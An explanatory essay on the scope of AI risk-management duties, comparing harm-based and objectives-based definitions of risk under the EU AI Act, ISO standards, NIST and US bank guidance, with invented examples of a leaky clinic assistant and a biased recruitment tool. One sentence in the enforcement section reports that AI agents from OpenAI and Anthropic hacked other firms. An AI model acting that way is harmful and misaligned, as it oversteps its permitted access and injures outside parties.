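# Whose harm counts: the scope of risk-management duties for general-purpose AI

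## What a risk-management duty is, and two meanings of "risk"

A risk-management duty is a legal obligation to identify, analyse, evaluate and reduce risks, and to keep doing so while the product is in use. European law has long regulated the safety of machinery, toys and medical devices. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places such a duty on companies that make certain kinds of AI, including the most capable general-purpose models.

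Such a duty leaves open whose harm counts. A company that asks only what could hurt its own business may list very different risks from one that asks what its product could do to other people. If a company leaves a risk off its list, nobody estimates that risk or has to reduce it.

### Who owes the duty, and since when

A general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU's legal definition, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, requires "significant generality" and excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission also gave companies a rule of thumb that a model counts if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 floating-point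 operations (single arithmetic steps) to train. PubAffairs Bruxelles reproduced this rule in *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes models as components that need further parts, such as a user interface, to become AI systems. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains a GPT model. The same model can be used in both a poetry toy and a tool that sorts job applications, and the model's maker may know little about either.

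The Act assigns duties by role. The provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses a system in its own work. Suppose a software firm licenses a model from an AI company, builds an appointment assistant on it and sells the assistant to medical clinics. The AI company is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and each clinic is a deployer. A company that builds a product on its own model is the provider of both. A patient who types her symptoms into the assistant from home is neither a provider nor a deployer, because the definition of deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. She has the most to lose from a mistake, and she depends on the others to take that harm into account.

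Only some providers owe a risk-management duty under the AI Act. Article 9 binds providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A separate version of the duty binds providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Other providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties. They must document certain information, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Most AI systems carry no obligations under the Act, and the Commission put the share at 85% when it drafted the law.

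The duties also take effect at different times. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already have their own EU safety rules. So in December 2026 the only enforceable risk-management duty in the Act is the one on the most capable models.

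The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over harm to outsiders, after their AI agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such cases. On 4 December, *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Cyprus News Agency, said that both companies should expect EU investigations.

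### The steps, with one example

The vocabulary of risk management comes largely from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, a federation of national standards bodies. Its general guideline, ISO's *Risk management* (2018), known by its number, ISO 31000, divides the work into identification, analysis, evaluation, treatment, and monitoring and review. The appointment assistant can serve to show what each step involves. (It might well fall outside the high-risk category, in which case the Act would require little more than telling patients that they are talking to a machine. The steps are the same either way. The numbers are invented.)

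To identify risks, the software firm's engineers list what could go wrong when clinics use the assistant as intended and when people misuse it in ways the firm could reasonably foresee. One risk on the list is that the assistant shows one patient another patient's medical details.

Next they analyse that entry, which means estimating how likely it is and how bad it would be. They run 50,000 scripted conversations and find five leaks, a rate of one in 10,000. The clinics handle 200,000 conversations a month. If real patients behave like the scripts, which is a big assumption, the firm should expect about 20 leaks a month.

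In evaluation, the firm compares the estimate with a level of risk it has decided it can accept. A firm that picks this level after seeing the results can make any result acceptable. To prevent this, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Both the remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the text does not specify who judges this or by what measure.

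Say the firm decides that 20 leaks a month is too many. It now has to treat the risk. The best fix is to redesign the assistant so that it can open only the record of the patient who has logged in. If some risk is left, the engineers add a guard, such as a filter that blocks any reply containing another person's name. Warnings to clinic staff come last. Article 9 has this order, and so does *Safety aspects* (2014), an older guide for people who draft safety standards, which ISO wrote with the International Electrotechnical Commission and which is usually called Guide 51. Guide 51 bases the order on experience, which shows that even well-designed guards fail and that people do not always follow instructions.

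The firm then monitors the system by reading complaints, checking logs and testing again after each change, since an update to the underlying model could bring the leak back. If a second run of 50,000 conversations turned up one leak, that would still imply about four a month, and the engineers would repeat the earlier steps. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process that runs throughout the system's life.

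In the example, the firm counted leaks but did not estimate how bad a leak would be, which is the other half of the analysis. To estimate that, it has to know whose harm to count, and the standards differ on this.

### Two definitions

In ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive, negative or both. The chance that a product launch will sell twice as well as planned is therefore a risk, as is the chance that it will flop. The guideline covers risk "faced by organizations", and its introduction addresses people who create and protect value in them. The introduction to the 2009 edition explicitly described risk as the effect of uncertainty on "an organization's objectives". The drafters cut that sentence in 2018 but kept the focus on organisations. The sentence appears as struck-out text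 in a comparison of the two editions that ISO published with *Risk management* (2018). ISO is preparing a third edition, so the wording may change again.

Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of how probable harm is and how severe it would be, so possible gains are not part of risk. The probability depends on how far people are exposed to a hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether anyone can avoid or limit the harm. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society", so a manufacturer's own willingness to accept a risk is not enough to make it tolerable.

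EU lawmakers chose the harm definition, and Article 3(2) of the AI Act uses almost the same words as the guide. The European Commission has presented the choice as deliberate. In the slides for its *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), the official Tatjana Evas aligned the Act with Guide 51 and wrote that its definition "stands in contrast" to definitions based on uncertainty. A colleague listed the definition of risk among the points where ISO's own AI standards, which follow ISO 31000, do not match the Act.

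In one leak, the appointment assistant shows a man the HIV treatment schedule of a woman who lives on his street. Two risk managers at the software firm had listed this event in their risk registers beforehand, each using a different definition of risk. The first had taken the firm's commercial goals as the objectives.

| | Risk as effect on objectives | Risk as probability and severity of harm |
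|---|---|---|
| What the entry describes | The firm loses clinic contracts, pays lawyers and gets bad press | A patient loses control of who knows her diagnosis |
| What makes it severe | The size of the firm's loss | The damage to the patient |
| What happens if the firm buys insurance against claims | The risk falls | The risk stays the same |
| Whether a gain can offset it | Yes: the feature that leaks may also win customers | No: a gain is not part of the risk |
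| Who sets the acceptable level | The firm, by its own criteria | In Guide 51, the values of society |

Now suppose the man tells nobody and the woman never finds out, so the firm receives no complaint and loses no contract. In hindsight, the harm in the first manager's entry is close to zero, but the harm in the second manager's entry is as serious as before, at least if a breach of privacy counts as harm in itself. Conversely, if the assistant shows a journalist that someone has a dental check-up on Tuesday, the patient may hardly mind while the firm suffers serious harm.

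Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, makes the same distinction between "organisational" and "product safety" approaches. In his example, an AI system processes personal data unlawfully. The company faces legal and reputational consequences, and the people whose data it used have their privacy violated. He thinks companies should assess both, partly because each approach can reveal dangers that the other misses.

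The ISO definition can cover harm to other people. ISO's notes allow objectives of different kinds and at different levels, and its definition of a stakeholder includes anyone whom a decision affects. If a firm adopted "no patient's details reach another patient" as an objective, every leak would count in full. But the firm has to choose that objective, and it can later drop it. Under the harm definition, the patient's injury counts whether or not the firm has made preventing it a goal.

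Calculating risk as probability times severity doesn't settle whose harm is counted. Leone de Castris points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's framework for AI risk also combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, yet he places it on the organisational side. A firm could multiply the chance of a leak by the expected legal bill and get a valid measure of the risk to itself.

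What counts as a risk therefore depends on what counts as harm, and the two texts that define risk in terms of harm differ on this. Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. It doesn't mention rights, so the woman's exposed diagnosis is a harm only if something further happens, for example if the shock makes her ill or she stops going to the clinic. The AI Act doesn't define harm, but its Article 9 names risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Those rights are the ones in the EU Charter, such as privacy, non-discrimination and freedom of expression, so the leak counts at once. Leone de Castris treats the guide and the Act as sharing one notion of harm that includes rights, although the guide's definition leaves them out.

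### The question of scope

Choosing the harm definition therefore moves attention away from the company's objectives but doesn't settle whose harm counts. The leak harms one identifiable woman and can also be a loss to the provider. It may be part of a harm to a group, if the assistant confuses patients with similar names and most of its leaks affect one immigrant community where a few surnames are common. If enough people hear about such leaks, patients across the country may start to hide things from their doctors, which is a harm to society that wouldn't appear in any single patient's file.

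EU lawmakers used more than one of these. Article 9 limits the duty for high-risk systems to health, safety and fundamental rights, and narrows it further to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The definition of a "serious incident" adds serious harm to property or the environment and disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition of systemic risk extends to "society as a whole". A provider whose model sits inside a high-risk system can face all three provisions in the same product.

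How wide the scope should be depends partly on principle and partly on what a company can find out. The software firm can see its own losses in its accounts, and with some effort it can trace the woman whose schedule leaked. The surname pattern will appear only if someone compares leak rates across groups of patients, which may require the firm to collect more sensitive data than it holds now. If patients across the country became less candid with their doctors, the firm's logs would not show it.

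## How individual, group and societal harm are defined

A patient who stops confiding in her doctor because she has read about leaks of patient files has lost something, even if her own file was never leaked. A court would probably not help her, because she would have to show an injury of her own. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, classifies AI harms in a way that includes people in her position.

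### Smuha's typology

Smuha follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in defining harm as a wrongful setback to an interest. She includes breaches of rights, so a harm need not be physical. An applicant who loses a job to a better-qualified rival has not been harmed in this sense, because the setback is not wrongful. Arguably, the applicant has been harmed if the job was lost because software misread her CV.

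Individual harm sets back the interests of an identifiable person. Smuha's example is a biased facial recognition system that leads to wrongful discrimination against a person of colour. Group harm, which Smuha calls collective harm, sets back the interests of a number of people at once, and she treats it as the sum of the harms to its members. The members may be strangers who share only their skin colour. Societal harm sets back an interest of society at large, "going over and above the sum of individual interests".

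Societal harm goes beyond harm to individuals and groups because even someone the cameras never scan, and who belongs to no group they misidentify, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Adding up the harms to misidentified people would leave that interest out.

Smuha gives two more examples. In the first, a campaign profiles voters and targets them with manipulative messages. The voters may have agreed to the data collection and may not mind the messages, but the election result also affects their neighbours, who agreed to nothing. In the second, officials rely on AI to decide about welfare benefits or tax fraud without being able to check whether the software applies the law correctly. A person who wrongly loses her benefits may be able to appeal, but people who never go to court also depend on officials being accountable for the legality of their decisions.

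One could reply that societal harm is still a sum of individual harms. If every citizen has an interest in fair elections, a manipulated election sets back millions of individual interests, which in principle somebody could add up. Smuha's examples don't really rule this out, but they do support the more modest claim that the victims include many people whom the system never processed. A company that counts only its users and the people it makes decisions about will therefore undercount those harmed. That is enough to decide the scope of a duty, so a regulator doesn't need to settle whether society has interests separate from those of its members.

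She also gives practical reasons why a legal system built on individual claims misses such harms. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them, or can't prove it (the "knowledge gap problem"). If they do know, the damage to each person may be too small to justify the cost of a complaint (the "threshold problem"). Or they may have signed away their protection for personal gain, which also makes it harder for anyone else to act (the "egocentrism problem"). Societal harm is also much harder to see than an oil spill. It tends to appear late and usually builds up from many repetitions of a practice, often by several organisations.

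### The lists in NIST's framework and the AI Act

Companies work from checklists more often than from legal theory. The best-known American checklist is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides harms into those to people, organisations and ecosystems. Harm to people has three levels: the individual (a person's rights, safety or economic opportunity), the group or community (discrimination against part of the population) and society (damage to democratic participation or access to education). Harm to an organisation includes lost money, security breaches and a damaged reputation. Harm to an ecosystem includes damage to the natural environment, the global financial system and supply chains.

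These are examples rather than definitions, and NIST does not require that a harm be wrongful. The larger difference from Smuha is that NIST counts the organisation itself as a possible victim. A company that follows the framework can record a privacy violation and the resulting bad press in the same register, as separate harms to different parties. NIST also doesn't prescribe how much risk is too much. It describes risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. So Leone de Castris had some reason to place the framework on the organisational side, even though its list of possible victims runs from individuals to "the planet".

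NIST is revising the framework. According to its website, the White House's AI Action Plan instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, called the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 (SI stands for "super intelligence"). The topics on the White House's list mostly concern groups, society and the environment, so the upper levels of the 2023 scheme could lose the most in the revision.

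Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, a passage of the preamble that explains systemic risk, has wording similar to NIST's three levels. (Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties themselves.) The European Commission's *Recital 110* page lists the danger that a biased model could put "individuals, communities or societies" at risk. This phrase applies only to bias, one of many items on the list, so it doesn't turn every harm to an individual into a systemic risk. Other items are about scale: major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, or a single event that sets off a chain reaction through a whole city, field of activity or community.

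The recital doesn't define "community". A provider could read the word as a large number of people in one place, because it appears next to "city", or as people with a shared identity, because it appears next to "discrimination". For more detail, providers can turn to the EU's Code of Practice, which sorts systemic risks into five types.

### A tool that screens job applications

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model. Employers use the tool to read applications and recommend whom to interview. One applicant, Irena, spent six years at a shipping company and left on good terms. The model produces a summary of her CV that falsely describes her as dismissed by the company for misconduct, and the recruiter does not invite her to an interview.

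This is the simplest kind of individual harm, with one victim and a false statement about her. In principle, it could be remedied by correcting the summary and rereading her application, but in practice she gets a standard rejection email and never hears about the alleged misconduct.

The tool also scores cover letters, and on average it gives lower marks to people who write in a regional dialect. Suppose 1,000 dialect writers and 1,000 equally qualified standard-language writers apply, and the tool recommends 420 of the dialect writers and 560 of the others. About 140 people then missed an interview because of how they write. Nobody can tell which 140, because any of the 580 rejected dialect writers might have been rejected anyway, as 440 of the standard-language writers were. In this case, one can know the total of Smuha's sum without knowing any of the items in it.

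US regulators use a rule of thumb for such patterns called the four-fifths rule. They may investigate if a group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is too large to be due to chance. In the invented case, the ratio is 420 to 560, or 75%.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied this rule to records of about 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Across the whole dataset, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%, which is well within the rule. The researchers then tested each position separately, because US guidelines treat discrimination job by job. Although pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built, about 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on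 Black applicants, and roughly a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to those positions.

Only 40% of applicants stated their race, and pymetrics scored people on how they played online games, so the figures may not hold for language models that read cover letters. The data still show that averaging over the wrong unit can hide harm to a group.

### What "group harm" can mean

The 140 missed interviews are group harm in the simplest sense, which is many people suffering individual harms with a shared cause. Smuha calls this collective harm. If the firm fixed the tool and gave all 140 people a fair interview, it would repair the damage.

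A group can also lose standing, and getting interviews doesn't restore it. If recruitment tools keep marking down a dialect, its speakers learn that it is considered unprofessional. They stop using it in letters and later at work, and some parents stop speaking it with their children. A retired speaker who won't apply for another job is worse off too, because her dialect is losing its place in public life. Researchers who study algorithmic bias often call this loss of standing representational harm, to distinguish it from the loss of something concrete like a job.

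The loss of a dialect doesn't fit Smuha's definition of collective harm well, because the definition adds up harms to individuals and hardly any speaker could point to a personal injury. It doesn't quite fit as a harm to society's interest in equality either, since a dialect can die out in a country that is becoming more equal in every other respect.

Some groups exist only because software sorted people into them. Pymetrics trained a model for each client by comparing the game results of at least 50 people already working in the role, who served as examples of success, with random profiles from its database. Applicants who didn't play like the current staff became a group in a sense, though they had no name for themselves, no common history and no means of recognising one another. LSE's *Visualising societal harms of AI* (2023), a blog post that restates Smuha's typology, mentions people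 with similar browsing habits as another such collective.

*Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, addresses this problem. Its central concern is that data analysis often targets types of people, and each person's identity matters little, so hiding individual identities may not protect anybody. Withholding one's own data doesn't help much either. Smuha, citing the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, notes that a company can use one person's data to target another who never gave it anything similar.

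Discrimination law mostly protects people by listed traits such as sex or ethnicity, so it can leave out groups created by algorithms. Sandra Wachter argued in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that these groups deserve protection even when they match none of the listed traits, because members often can't see or change the characteristics that count against them.

The groups that automated systems sort people into sometimes overlap with protected groups. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making* (2025) describes an employer that filters applicants by how near they live to work, and so excludes people of colour. The chart lists this as unfair but typically legal, whereas it lists a tool that rejects people by their year of birth as illegal.

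Every selection rule creates a group of people who fail it, but not every such group is a victim. An airline that rejects pilots with poor eyesight, for example, has not wronged them. If harm has to be wrongful, the group must have some further complaint, which might be that the trait has nothing to do with the job or that it counts against people wherever they apply.

### When most employers use the same tool

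If most employers in the country adopted the recruitment tool, the false claim that Irena was dismissed could appear in one summary after another, and people whose writing the model rates poorly would be rated poorly everywhere. Computer scientists call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) credits the term to Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and describes the extreme case, in which every company runs the same system with the same criteria, so each applicant gets an interview everywhere or nowhere. The paper also proposes that sharing components is enough to make systems' outcomes more alike. This matters for general-purpose models because rival recruitment tools may run on the same one.

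*Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) objects to monoculture because it creates a bottleneck that people must pass through to reach many different opportunities. The paper cites Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's view that excluding the same people at scale is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

The pymetrics data offer the first large test with real applicants. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4% of people who applied to ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the decisions had been independent, ten applications would have brought the share of people rejected everywhere below 0.1%, but with these models it would take 25. In the largest earlier study of hiring decisions, which sent 83,000 applications to big American firms, rejection everywhere was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent.

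One bad result could affect an applicant's other applications. Some pymetrics models served more than one company, so a rejection at one was automatically a rejection at the others. Pymetrics also stored people's game results and reused them for 330 days. Still, the researchers ran every applicant through every model and found that each would have passed at least one, although some would have had to apply very widely to find it.

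Raghavan has since become sceptical of the dangers of monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves exactly as many people without one as a mixture of algorithms does. They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each, one after the other. If the firms share a ranking, C goes jobless in two of the six possible orders, the two that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, C goes jobless in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also one in three. Even under a shared ranking, the runner-up at one firm can get the next job, because the person who beat her has already been hired.

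The same reasoning applies to groups, but the result depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If one knows nothing about them, a given group is as likely to end up jobless under one shared ranking as under many. If every available algorithm puts some group or other at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a whole group ends up jobless. If none of them does, using many algorithms is riskier, because bad luck across their rankings can still leave a whole group without work. Hedden and Raghavan don't think any of these assumptions is obviously the most realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when all decisions go through one algorithm.

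The two papers are compatible. Bommasani and colleagues counted who passed the screening, while Hedden and Raghavan count who ends up with a job. Hedden and Raghavan think that passing a screening is worth little to someone who isn't hired, which seems right for a single round of hiring.

But people look for work more than once. Hedden and Raghavan, for another purpose, use a case in which one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them A, C, B. If the first firm hires first, it takes A, the other takes C, and B is left without a job. If the other firm hires first, C is left without one. So if the order varied from year to year, B and C would each be out of work in some years. If both firms always used the same ranking, the same person would be out of work every year. Total unemployment is the same in both cases, but a decade without work is surely worse for one person than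 scattered years are for two. On this view, the damage from monoculture is mainly a deeper individual harm. It is also a group harm if the people ranked last tend to speak the same dialect.

There may also be a societal harm. Hedden and Raghavan find the objection from information more compelling than the one from exclusion. When employers use many different algorithms, some can correct the mistakes of others, and employers are more likely to try unusual candidates and learn from the results. A country with one algorithm may fill every vacancy and still put many people in the wrong jobs. No single applicant could complain of that, and no group need do worse than another. Firms could recover much of the loss by combining many algorithms into one, although Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this is practical. NIST's later guidance on generative AI includes a related risk, "harmful bias and homogenization",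 among its twelve, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without Accounting for Bias and Discrimination, AI Safety Standards Will Fall Short*.

An employer that audits its own hiring can't detect any of this, because it doesn't know who else turned the applicant down. The maker of the tool might be able to. The underlying model may be the common cause of all the rejections, but other companies, not the model's provider, hold the applicants' records.

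### The environment, future people and very small harms

Environmental damage is the most familiar of the harms that don't fit neatly at any level. Guide 51 counts it as harm, and NIST puts it under ecosystems, separate from harm to people. Smuha treats a clean environment as an interest that society shares, and uses environmental law as her model for protecting such interests. The choice between these approaches makes no difference when pollution reaches somebody's drinking water, but it matters if a data centre dries out a marsh that nobody visits or depends on. NIST could list that as harm to the ecosystem, while Smuha's definition would cover it only through some human interest. Recital 110 doesn't mention the environment, although its reference to serious consequences for public health would cover some environmental damage.

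Future people raise a different difficulty, because individual harm requires an identifiable victim and they don't have identities yet. Smuha notes that pollution can harm future generations, and NIST quotes a definition of sustainability that includes preserving their ability to meet their own needs, but NIST's list of who can suffer harm doesn't name them. Philosophers also worry about what Derek Parfit called the non-identity problem. A large enough policy changes who is born, so the people who live with its results can't say that they would have been better off without it, because they would not have existed.

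With hiring software, future harm is usually closer than that. A tool that learns from current employees will help choose the next ones, and a later version may learn from those. A child who speaks the dialect today could be assessed in fifteen years by a tool whose standard for a good employee came from people its predecessors helped select. Because she already exists, she would be an ordinary victim of individual harm, even though the harm would occur years from now. A company that considers harm only up to its next product release would not count her.

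Harms too small for anyone to notice are perhaps the hardest to classify. Some of them add up across many people. If three million applicants each spend ten minutes rewriting a letter to suit the software, they lose half a million hours in total, or about what 250 people work in a year. An assessor can include this loss as long as she doesn't round each ten minutes down to zero.

Other harms don't add up in that way. When one employer adopts the recruitment tool, the people it rejects can apply elsewhere, and the same is true when a tenth employer adopts it. If enough employers adopt it, rejected applicants have almost nowhere left to apply, but no single employer caused that, and each could truthfully say that its own decision made almost no difference. Smuha calls this the problem of many hands, and she finds it within AI systems and within organisations as well as between them. The companies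 may all have acted lawfully. In National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks*, the trade policy adviser Heidi Lund argues that the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems fall outside the EU's rules because those rules cover technical risks, illegal content and harm to individuals. To catch such a harm, a company would have to assess what happens if its competitors and customers all do the same, which is much harder to estimate than the error rate of its own product.

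## Position one: manage the risks to the company's own objectives

A company can avoid most of these difficulties by adopting a provider-centred scope, which counts a harm only if it affects the company's own objectives, such as its income, reputation and legal exposure. The analysis still includes the dialect speakers who miss interviews, but only because they might sue or talk to a newspaper. Companies manage fraud, fires and currency losses in much the same way, and the main international standards let them manage AI risks this way too.

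### How the ISO standards rank risks

In ISO 31000, the purpose of risk management is "the creation and protection of value". Top management aligns risk management with the organisation's objectives and strategy, and decides how much risk, and of what type, the organisation may take, which risk managers usually call the risk appetite. The risk appetite guides the risk criteria, which are used to judge whether a particular risk is acceptable. The board, or whichever body oversees management, makes sure the risks are appropriate given the objectives.

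ISO 31000 also defines a consequence as the "outcome of an event affecting objectives". If an outcome affects none of the organisation's objectives, it isn't a consequence in this sense, however badly it harms someone else. Legal duties still count, because under the standard management should also recognise the organisation's obligations and voluntary commitments.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2024), adapts this guideline to AI. The governing body sets the objectives and the risk appetite, and managers identify, assess and treat the risks. Organisations should assess the AI risks "to which they are exposed". They should also talk to outside groups and watch for effects on privacy, employment and human rights, because AI can affect people nobody initially considered. Under the standard, a developer whose contracts prevent it from tracking how customers use a system should take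 that limit into account in its risk management, which is especially relevant to providers of general-purpose models.

Both documents contain only recommendations, whereas ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 42001, contains requirements, and an outside auditor can certify that a company meets them. Under clause 6.1.2, which covers risk assessment, the company must already have objectives for its AI and criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It then identifies risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". For each risk, it assesses the potential consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimates the likelihood where it can, and works out a level of risk. Finally, it compares the levels with its criteria and decides which risks to treat first.

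So harm to outsiders counts under clause 6.1.2, but only at the second step, after the company has picked out the risks that bear on its objectives. If low scores for dialect speakers would not interfere with any of the recruitment firm's objectives, the firm may never ask what those scores do to the applicants.

After the assessment, the company chooses measures to reduce the risks. It has to check them against the reference controls in an annex and justify leaving out any of those controls. Designated managers then approve the risks that remain. The company also decides which outside parties are relevant to its AI management and which of their requirements it will address.

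### A risk register for the recruitment tool

Companies record the results in a risk register. Suppose that the recruitment firm's only objective is profit, and that its board accepts any risk that would cost less than €50,000 a year on average. With invented numbers, its register might contain these entries:

| Event | Effect on the firm | Chance in a year | Loss if it happens | Average yearly loss | Decision |
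|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool fails during a client's busiest hiring month | Refunds | 60% | €200,000 | €120,000 | Pay for a backup |
| An update to the underlying model makes the summaries worse | A large client leaves | 10% | €900,000 | €90,000 | Test every update |
| Dialect speakers prove that the tool marks them down | Lawsuit and settlement | 2% | €1.5 million | €30,000 | Accept |
| An applicant discovers a false statement in her summary | Claim for damages | 1% | €100,000 | €1,000 | Accept |

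Irena's case is in the last row. The 1% is the chance that an applicant finds out and makes a claim, so the entry would stay at the bottom even if the tool made false statements every day. The register can also include gains, since ISO's definition of risk covers them. For example, a 20% chance of making a €600,000 profit by selling the tool to a ministry would appear as +€120,000.

In practice, companies often list more in their risk registers than risks to their own objectives. Schellman, which certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001, describes the risk assessment that the company StackAware carried out for the standard. Besides weaknesses in its cybersecurity, StackAware listed political bias, copyright infringement and model collapse (the decline in quality when models train on other models' output). At least political bias and copyright infringement can harm people outside the company.

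A company can also exempt some harms from its risk appetite. Rio Tinto's *Risk management standard* defines risk appetite as the risks the mining group is willing to take to meet its objectives, in line with its values and the law. But managers must reduce health and safety risks until they are "As Low As Reasonably Practicable". A mine manager therefore can't accept a danger to workers merely because the expected compensation is small.

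### The American guidance on bank models

American banks have years of experience with a duty of this kind. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on the statistical models that banks use to set prices, grant loans and estimate losses. The regulators warned in the guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7, that a bad model could lead to financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation. Supervisors expected banks to follow the guidance even though it was not law, and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their suppliers relied on it heavily.

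On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If a model wrongly rejects a good borrower, this definition covers the interest the bank loses but not the harm to the borrower from being denied the loan. She has to rely on other laws, such as the ban on discrimination in lending.

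The new guidance keeps some demanding practices. Independent experts should challenge each model, and they need enough standing in the bank to get it changed. Banks should also look at the combined risk from models that share data or assumptions, because one mistake could affect all of them. This concern resembles the worry about algorithmic monoculture, but each bank looks only at its own models.

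The guidance is now a weak precedent for AI companies, though. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use such systems.

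Supervisors who protect a large bank from its own models are partly protecting the public, because depositors, other banks and taxpayers may suffer if the bank fails. This is another reason to count a bank's losses, but it doesn't carry over easily to AI. A recruitment firm, for example, can stay solvent while its tool keeps people out of work.

### The case for a provider-centred scope

Supporters of this position can argue that companies are already set up to manage risks to their own objectives. Directors answer for the company's fortunes and have risk committees, auditors and budgets for the purpose. If a manager presents an AI risk as a threat to the company's objectives, it goes on the same list as fraud and fire, and somebody has to deal with it. A separate report on harm to society could easily be left with nobody responsible for acting on it. According to the AI Standards Hub, some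 early adopters of ISO/IEC 42001 argue that companies should treat AI risks like any other risk, although they find AI risks more subjective.

ISO 31000 also works for every kind of organisation, including a model provider, a three-person software firm, a charity and a tax office. A legislator who writes a list of harms, by contrast, has to guess which ones matter for each. A shared method may also help companies along the supply chain. An employer that expects a discrimination claim can ask the recruitment firm to bear the cost, and the firm can ask the same of the model's provider. The companies then have a reason to find out how each other's products behave.

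Another practical advantage is that compliance can be certified. An auditor can check that a company has set its criteria, applied them, kept records and had managers approve the remaining risks. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a process that can give consistent and comparable results when repeated. Certifying that a model does no harm to society would be much harder. The drawback is that certification covers the company's process and does not limit the harm its product may do.

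This position also leaves room for the company's judgment. The people who build a product usually know more about it than a regulator does, and they can weigh its benefits against its harms. The recruitment tool may misread some CVs but still misread fewer than tired recruiters do. A duty that counted only harm might push the firm to withdraw the tool even though it helps applicants on the whole.

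Supporters answer the objection that this approach leaves Irena out by arguing that harm to outsiders comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines and lost customers. In the register above, the dialect entry has an average loss of €30,000 a year, so the firm accepts the risk. If a new law raised the likely cost of losing such a case to €10 million, the average loss would rise to €200,000 and the entry would move to the top of the list. The firm would then look for the cheapest way to fix the problem, without an official having to tell it how. Supporters therefore think the state should set penalties that match the harm and let the company decide how to manage the risk.

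The legal costs seem to be growing. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that American lawsuits over generative AI increased by 978% between 2021 and 2025. The starting point must have been very low, since ChatGPT only appeared at the end of 2022. But the report also found large gaps in standard insurance policies, so companies may have to pay some of these costs themselves.

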